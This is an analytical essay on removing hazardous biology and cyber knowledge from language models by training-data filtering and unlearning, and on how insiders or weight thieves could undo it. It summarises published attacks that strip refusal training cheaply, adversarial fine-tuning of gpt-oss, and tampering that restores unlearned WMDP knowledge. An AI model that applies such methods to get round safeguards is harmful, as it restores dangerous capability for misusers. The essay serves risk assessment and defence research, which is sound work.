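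Developers have published much less about who may use these versions. Anthropic has described its controls on access to the weights, but an employee can question a model through an internal interface without having access to the weights. Those controls therefore don't determine who can question a helpful-only model, or whether the company's classifiers screen the answers. The same uncertainty applies to contractors, who may need accounts on internal systems to test models or prepare training data. Outsiders have little basis for judging this risk, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes part of it.

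Whether removal helps depends on when the developer does it. If the developer filters the original training data, every version made from that model lacks the knowledge, including the helpful-only one. That version would still answer anything an insider asked, but it could draw only on what it had learned from the remaining text. If the developer instead applies unlearning at the very end, and only to the version it sells, the helpful-only version keeps the dangerous knowledge.

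Early filtering is probably most useful here, because account permissions and logs may be the only other protection. The insider could still put the missing knowledge in the prompt, but would have to find the documents first, and the company's logs would record them.

A developer that filters its models may still want one that knows the dangerous material, either to train classifiers or to measure how much difference the filtering made. Removal then reduces the number of people who can misuse the knowledge, but not to zero. In a hypothetical company where 300 employees can use helpful-only models and ten of them need one with the knowledge intact, giving the other 290 filtered versions would cut the number of potential misusers by about 97%. The risk would fall by the same proportion only if all 300 were equally likely to misuse the model. The ten would probably include the company's own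 weapons specialists, who are likely to have passed more checks than their colleagues but would also know best what to ask.

### Restoring the knowledge on company machines

Some insiders can start training runs. They could fine-tune a filtered model on dangerous text, use the result on the company's own hardware and delete it afterwards. Limits on outgoing data would not stop them, because the weights would never leave the company's systems.

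Removal is weakest against this insider. The employer has already paid for the computing and much of the expertise needed to restore the knowledge. Its training software is built for its own models, and colleagues can help when a run fails. The insider still needs the text that was filtered out, but that may also be available inside the company if it kept a copy. An experiment showing that restoration would be expensive for an outsider may therefore be a poor guide to what it would cost an employee.

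Removal still forces the insider to do more work, and to do it more visibly. Asking a helpful-only model a question takes seconds and looks much like a safety tester's ordinary work. Restoring the removed knowledge requires collecting documents, reserving processors and saving a new version of the model, and each step can leave a record under the employee's name. A company could require a second person to approve any training run that starts from its most capable models. It could also run a classifier over the training text before a run begins, as some developers might already do for customers who pay to fine-tune a model. A small run would be easier to hide at a company whose researchers start many of them every day.

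The OpenAI case suggests that such records are more useful for identifying a suspect than for stopping one. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used a workplace tool to make repeated inquiries about meeting rooms and calendars before the device appeared, and that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card. OpenAI says its own models helped it work out who had planted the device. But according to Bot Mutiny, the inquiries came before September 28, and it was the discovery of the device two days later that led to an arrest. The prospect of being identified may be enough to deter an employee who has a career to lose, but an insider who needs a single set of answers could have them before anybody reads the log.

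## What happens once weights are out: LLaMA, gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Someone who steals a closed model is unlikely to publish what they did with it. The best substitute evidence comes from models whose weights became public, because people alter those openly and report the resources it took. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 after filtering its training data and attacking the model to see how dangerous an outsider could make it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks.

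### Why Meta could not recall LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March, according to the security news site CyberScoop, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the link spread quickly. Soon anyone could get the model through torrents. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

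People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to each other, so deleting one copy changes little for everyone else. Meta could ask websites to take down copies or links, but it couldn't delete the file from private computers that already held it. Its approval process had protected the weights only as long as every approved researcher kept them private. A stolen model may not spread this way, because the thief may prefer to keep it. But if the thief sells or shares the file, the developer is in much the same position as Meta was.

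Altered versions of LLaMA appeared within weeks. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Alpaca shows how soon a competent team could turn the raw model into a more useful one. It isn't evidence that the leak helped anybody, because Meta meant university researchers to have the weights.

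According to the article, openly shared models had so far done much more good than harm. That judgment was about the models of early 2023, which were far weaker than today's, so it should not do much to reassure a developer worried about losing the weights of a current one.

### The price of removing refusals

The original LLaMA had no refusal training to remove. Meta invested heavily in such training for the next generation, Llama 2-Chat. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes an attack that undid this training with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The modified version of the largest model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general ability on two others.

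A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that removing the refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took 45 minutes on one rented processor and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-weight version took five minutes and less than 50 cents, or half an hour on a free online service. Newer techniques cut the times to 30 minutes for the larger version and one minute for the smaller. The same job had taken hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

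Whoever removes the refusals this way can share the result as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the model can attach. The full 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than a thousand times as much. After a leak, the add-on would therefore be much easier to share than the model itself.

By 2024 computing power was no longer an obstacle to altering a model, but the work still took some expertise. In May the public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report that the process had become dramatically more accessible and popular in recent months. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, points out that many users don't need to alter a model themselves, because other people have already posted altered versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

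These prices are for models that fit on one processor, but a stolen frontier model would need many. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them would cost about $60 an hour at the price implied by the Llama 3 figures, which is a little over $3 an hour per processor. Training a model takes more memory than running it, so the actual cost would be higher, but probably still small compared with the cost of stealing the model.

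### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Removing a model's refusals gives whoever holds the weights access to whatever knowledge the model contains. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is more informative about knowledge removal, because the company had removed some knowledge from the model and then tried to make it dangerous anyway.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes to the training data for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The reuse of the filters implies that OpenAI had already filtered GPT-4o, a closed model, for CBRN material.

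The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The computing budget alone is at least as large as the one RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate's whole operation, so the imagined attacker is more like a well-funded company or a state than the thieves whom removing knowledge would hinder most.

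OpenAI staff played this attacker, using the company's best methods on the larger gpt-oss model. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it on public and internal questions and taught it to search the web while answering. They also had another model plant errors in laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it had trailed human experts most at this task in early experiments.

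OpenAI mainly compared the attacked gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model that also had web access.

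The attacked version of gpt-oss was usually the strongest of the open models, but by small margins. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same hostile training, so the real margins were probably smaller. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

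That conclusion doesn't apply to a closed model stolen at the same time. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released the month before, as High in biology. A thief who took the strongest closed model that summer would have started above the High threshold, which gpt-oss didn't reach even after OpenAI's attack on it.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version did better than the human experts. Web search makes filtering less useful because a model can look up published facts it never learned. But search can't supply knowledge that isn't online, and gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that task.

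OpenAI also tested the effect of reducing gpt-oss's biology data by comparing the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, they scored about the same on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect, and suggest that an attacker might gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text.

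I'd be wary of reading this as a verdict on filtering.

Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, because a fact that appears in many documents will still appear in half of them. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. The comparison was about the reduced datasets, so it can't isolate the effect of the CBRN filter.

The researchers did not try the most direct attack on that filter, training the model on the documents it had removed. They list this as a limitation and acknowledge that it might have made the model more capable. Their "worst case" therefore covers only what a skilled team achieved with refusal removal, web search and specialised practice. Other researchers have since measured what happens when an attacker gives a model back the biology text that was filtered out.

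The cybersecurity attack achieved much less. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

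Removing refusals made no difference here, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web search produced something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model lost time on slow programs, made mistakes with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. Retrying could make up for some of this, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code in private, but would risk discovery on a live system.

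gpt-oss also scored well below the best closed model in later government cybersecurity tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it 42.2 on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 50.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On a set of competition puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5 and 40.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

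### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

By October 2026, open models no longer had the weaknesses that had limited gpt-oss. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training on text. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

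Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. According to Maier, the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with neither removed, and comparing the two gives a rare direct measurement of what removal does to a leading model.

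The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
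| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The version without the cuts scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal reversed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. Percentage points can understate a change near the top of a scale, and the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured in log odds of success, the removal reversed about 27% of the gain, so most of the new ability remained by either measure.

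Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026), which is a weaker goal than making the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the cuts also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. This is a reasonable way to limit the effect of one release, but the level of capability it allows rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added little.

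Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, who can use them to inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a reason not to remove much more security knowledge, because a model that can't recognise an exploitable flaw is less useful to the people trying to fix it.

So far, we know more from outside testing about K3 than about its successor. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 performed significantly below the newest models with strong cyber abilities (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Those tests came before the removal of dangerous knowledge and used different tasks from Moonshot's, so they can't confirm how much the removal achieved.

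The more useful test would be to train the released model on security tasks and measure how much training it takes to get back to 90.5%. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone with enough hardware try this. The result may matter less for hacking than it would for biology, because an attacker whose model already succeeds on 81% of tasks has little reason to train it further for the remaining 9.5 points.

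### Removing facts and removing skill

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, but this improved its hacking ability almost not at all. When Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, the model lost fairly little of that ability. Both results are probably due to the fact that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, using tools and persisting through a long task. Specialised training adds little if a model lacks those abilities, and a model that has them can work out much of what the missing material would have taught.

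Moonshot's result doesn't prove this. The filter may have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro may have kept knowledge from K3's original training. But K3 had that knowledge too and solved only a third of the tasks, so better general ability probably explains much of the difference.

A simple model shows why facts might be different:

*P* = *F* × *S*

The chance that a model completes a task, *P*, is the chance that it has the information the task requires, *F*, multiplied by the chance that it can use that information successfully, *S*. Suppose that filtering reduces *F* from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves *S* at 0.8. *P* then falls from 0.72 to 0.08. If the thief finds the right documents and pastes them into the prompt, *F* returns to 0.9 and *P* to 0.72.

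In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint, so *F* was already high and the removal could help mainly by lowering *S*. Real attackers often have the code too, because much important software is open source. A developer could lower *S* further only by weakening the model's general coding ability, which many customers pay for.

Recovering removed knowledge also works differently in hacking and biology. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so someone with the weights can rebuild the skill through trial and error, without the text that the developer removed. Computers can't check a biological protocol this way, so the holder of a filtered model needs documents, an expert or a laboratory to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

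This makes filtering more promising for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, but biology also takes skill. Finding the protocol errors that gpt-oss struggled with took judgment as well as facts, and later models may improve at such judgment without seeing any dangerous text. As *S* rises, missing information becomes a larger part of what stops a thief from getting a useful answer, so filtering is worth more if that information is hard to find. It is worth very little if a web search returns the information.

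## Unlearning after training: RMU and how fast it is undone

If facts are easier to remove from a model than skill, unlearning looks like the method that takes the least work, because the developer can apply it to a finished model and needs only a small collection of the unwanted text. But it guards against misuse of a stolen model only if it erases the facts, so that the thief has to find them elsewhere. Most of the evidence on whether it erases them comes from one benchmark and one unlearning method, which the same researchers published together in 2024.

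### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. It has 1,273 questions on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

A public test can't include the most dangerous information, so WMDP's questions cover earlier steps, neighbouring topics and components. Its developers also withheld 122 biology questions that experts thought too sensitive to publish. The model they tested on both sets scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that WMDP-Bio is a fair stand-in for more hazardous facts. Scores are weaker evidence of whether a model could help someone make a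 weapon. A model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a weapon maker would need, but one with a high score may still be unable to guide anyone through the work.

### How RMU works

The unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on dangerous text and its usual ones on everything else. It does this by minimising a sum of two terms:

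*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + α · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average over dangerous text of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average over ordinary text of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) − *M*<sub>old</sub>(*t*)‖²

*M*<sub>new</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>old</sub>(*t*) are the activations for token *t* at one chosen layer of the model being trained and of a frozen copy of the original, respectively. **u** is a random direction that is fixed during training, *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should go, and α is the weight on the second term.

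An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction that the researchers thought represented a novice. They then found that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the activations much larger, which makes them hard for later layers to process. The formula has no term for erasing the facts themselves.

RMU worked very well by the benchmark's own measure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and the last column shows scores on its virology section.

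| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The models' general knowledge barely changed, but two of the three did no better than guessing on ordinary virology questions. If a company sold such a model, its biologist customers would get a less useful product so that the weights would be less dangerous if stolen, leaked or misused.

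RMU also resisted some attacks. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but still got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, when the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hacking text they had used for unlearning, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

Li, Pan and colleagues reported this but treated it as outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before deploying a model. That is reasonable for customers who use the model through an interface, but it doesn't address theft. They also suggested giving approved researchers the original model, which is the version a thief would want.

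### Telling hidden facts from erased ones

A model that recovers the knowledge after training on the forbidden text may have learned it again, or may never have lost it. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that distinguishes these two explanations in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

They start from a strict definition. Suppose that a model knows the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed that fact only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

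*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is the mutual information between them, meaning how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They unlearn a set of facts unrelated to each other, such as the years of different events, then retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The model can't infer the remaining facts from the ones it was retrained on, so if it recovers them, they must have been in the weights all along. The likely explanation is that unlearning trained the model to fail on all questions of this kind, and retraining it on a few of them reverses that for the rest.

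They applied RMU and two other methods to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The facts were dates of historical events, general academic knowledge and WMDP questions chosen to avoid overlap. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's main training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, provided that the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, and the model would have regained around four-fifths of its original margin above chance.

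A control experiment supports Deeb and Roger's interpretation. They invented names and birth years, then retrained a model on some of them. The model had never seen any of these facts before, and its accuracy on the held-out birth years reached 31.2% at best, so training on some facts doesn't teach others. They also applied RMU so aggressively that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

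Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. For the invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's was still high. Experiments that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works. A frontier model would have learned most of its biology during its main training, and that knowledge seems harder to remove.

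A model that passed the test might still contain the facts, each hidden separately. The test also can't be used on a skill such as programming, which doesn't break up into independent facts.

### How little training it takes

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used an even smaller amount of harmless text. They fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had published on ten general biology papers with no overlap with the forbidden set. Three passes over the papers, or 30 weight updates, raised the model's WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 61.6%. It had scored 64.4% before unlearning, so it regained about 92% of what it had lost. With 1,000 papers it regained everything.

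After the same attack, a model trained to refuse questions about the same topics regained about 80%, so RMU was, if anything, slightly easier to undo than refusal training. A model trained with another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, regained only about two-thirds, but that method had also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

RMU could be undone without any training. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, removed a single direction from the model's activations, much as abliteration does for refusals. This restored much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. They concluded that RMU works mostly by adding junk to the activations, but also has a deeper effect that remains once the junk is removed. Łucki and colleagues then removed a different direction at each layer and got 64.7%, which suggests that RMU had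 hidden the remaining knowledge too, rather than erasing it.

Other unlearning methods might have worked better than RMU. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget dual-use biology, saved versions at several strengths, and attacked the resulting 65 models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and four of the methods, with a separate rating of how well each model writes.

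| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Writing, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation Rerouting looked nearly perfect when tested with prompts alone. The model kept its general ability but seemed to have lost its biology knowledge, and the best prompt recovered only two points. A developer who ran only these tests would have had no warning that the method fails once someone alters the model. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that withstood such changes, but it left the model barely able to write, and Łucki and colleagues point out that it stops only some kinds of fine-tuning.

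Some of these attacks used papers from the forbidden set, so a few of the recovered points may be new learning. A model can learn little in sixteen steps, though, and the two 2024 studies got similar results with unrelated material. The use of multiple-choice scores in all three studies is a better reason for caution. Łucki and colleagues found that some prompts made an RMU model choose correct answers again even though it still couldn't hold a normal conversation. Fine-tuning may repair both, but a recovered score doesn't prove that the model is useful again.

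### Attempts to make unlearning last

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why it is so hard to remove knowledge permanently by training a model to behave differently. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one.

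A new network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the old weights but doesn't show in the outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning first, then distilling the unlearned model into a new one. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, this made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as after perfect filtering.

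Distilling from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ<sub>start</sub> = (1 − α) θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβ*N*

*N* is random noise, β is its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. A larger α requires more compute and leaves less of the hidden knowledge. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute that retraining used. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

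For a frontier model, 60% of the original training cost would be a huge sum. The method makes more sense for a company that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones and could add an unlearning step to that process. The small model might then be fairly safe if it were stolen or leaked. But the large model would still have the dangerous knowledge, and a thief would probably prefer to steal that one.

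Lee and colleagues tried several attack settings and reported the most successful, which is a stronger test than many defences get. They also report that their method made unlearning harder to undo on WMDP. Still, the clearest results come from tiny models and attacks of 500 steps, and someone with a stolen copy can train for much longer. The method also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked, since the distilled model was less resistant to attack where RMU had done a poor job of removing multiplication and division.

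*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge within a model before removing it. Many current models are divided into sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. REX adds new experts, trains the model to concentrate hazardous knowledge in them, removes them, and then applies RMU lightly to what remains. The researchers then gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. On a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, this fine-tuning raised the RMU-treated model's score from 44.1% to 78.3% and the REX-treated model's score from 32.4% to 42.8%.

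This is a good result against a customer who fine-tunes the model for innocent reasons, but that persistence test didn't include an attack by a thief, who would choose training text to recover the biology knowledge. The comparison may be more informative about RMU, which lost nearly all its effect even though nobody was trying to undo it.

Preventing a model from learning new facts is even harder. Li and colleagues, whose gradient-sealing method tries to do this, first tested how well existing unlearning methods work on facts the model has never learned. They applied unlearning to some facts about invented authors, then trained the model on others. The RMU version's score for how readily it reproduced the answers rose from 0.03 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a preliminary experiment, they blocked learning in the tenth of internal channels that seemed most involved, but this reduced what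 the model learned by only 24%, presumably because much of the learning happened elsewhere in the model.

Developers can also apply unlearning to a filtered model, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with a billion-weight model, RMU increased the amount of text needed to recover the dangerous knowledge only from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens.

### What this means for a thief

Like refusal training, RMU and most similar methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and someone who holds the weights can recover it without any dangerous documents. Filtering the training data is more resistant because a thief has to supply the missing material.

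Undoing such unlearning would cost far less than stealing the model. Renting the processors to run a model the size of Kimi K3 might cost about $60 an hour. If training it takes ten times as many processors and each update takes a minute, 300 updates would take five hours and cost $3,000. That is ten times as many updates as Łucki and colleagues needed for most of the recovery. The experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion weights, so a frontier model might need more updates, but a criminal syndicate with a budget of $1 million could still afford a hundred times the price, or $300,000.

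A thief who compresses a stolen model and then trains it to repair the damage might undo the unlearning by accident. Brown and colleagues needed a billion tokens of text to repair a heavily compressed small model, four times as much as it took to reverse most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5. Compression itself may also undo some of the unlearning, since Che and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can be brittle when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits.

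Unlearning is more useful against an employee who can prompt an internal model but can't train or edit it, provided the company has applied unlearning to that model too. Prompt attacks recovered much less knowledge than tampering did for most of the unlearning methods Che and colleagues tested.

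## Filtering before training: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Unlearning leaves most of the dangerous facts in the model. Filtering the training data should avoid this, because the model never learns them. *Deep Ignorance* is probably the most detailed public test of how hard it is to add those facts to a filtered model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published it in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained one language model on ordinary text and others on filtered text, then attacked them all.

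### A word list and a classifier

The WMDP benchmark comes with 24,453 papers on hazardous areas of biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms.

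In a test, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous, a far larger share than on the web, so most of what the list flags in ordinary training text is probably harmless. The list includes the terms "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", so it could easily flag an article about public health.

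A classifier can clear some of these documents. The researchers trained one on about 198,000 labelled examples. Nearly all of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, but a website might present the same knowledge as a lecture or an exam, so they had a model rewrite some papers in those forms. They also set the classifier to err heavily towards removal, so it rejects a document if any part scores above about 1% on a scale from harmless to hazardous.

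The "strong" filter removes every document the word list flags, 8.4% of documents in the main training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" filter does the same in the main training, but in the final stage it removes only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects, 5.0% of the total. The researchers replaced the removed text with other documents so that every model trained on the same amount. Another version used the classifier in both stages with its threshold raised to 50%, and removed only 0.9% of the main training documents, about a ninth of what the word list flagged.

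Even the version that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. For a company, the main drawback of filtering is therefore likely to be losing useful knowledge along with the dangerous text.

### What the filtered models had not learned

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of following instructions.

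O'Brien and colleagues found that models can use shortcuts to raise their scores on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the answer options. The researchers removed these, leaving 868 harder questions. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on every version.

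| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, harder questions | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. On the harder multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of that margin may come from eliminating bad answers, and some may come from biology the models inferred from the text left after filtering.

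The researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the harder biology questions, so unfamiliarity with the test doesn't explain the lower scores.

General ability barely changed, even though filtering removed a twelfth of all documents. But the separate score for ordinary biology leaves out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what virologists, who are among the customers most likely to notice a loss, would lose.

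A company might want to remove less so that its customers lose less. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence so far and suggest that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it removes a niche topic. If that is right, a narrower filter would take less away from customers but also give weaker protection if the weights were stolen.

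O'Brien and colleagues also had an advantage that a real developer would lack. They built the filter from the same collection of papers that the test questions came from, so they knew roughly what the test would cover. Their unfiltered model also had relatively little dangerous knowledge to remove. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 72.4% on the full WMDP-Bio. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering.

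### Ten thousand steps of hostile training

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on nearly ideal material, the hazardous WMDP papers themselves. For each model, two passes through the papers took about 10,000 updates and 305 million tokens. They found no earlier attack on a model of at least a billion weights that had used as many updates or as many different examples.

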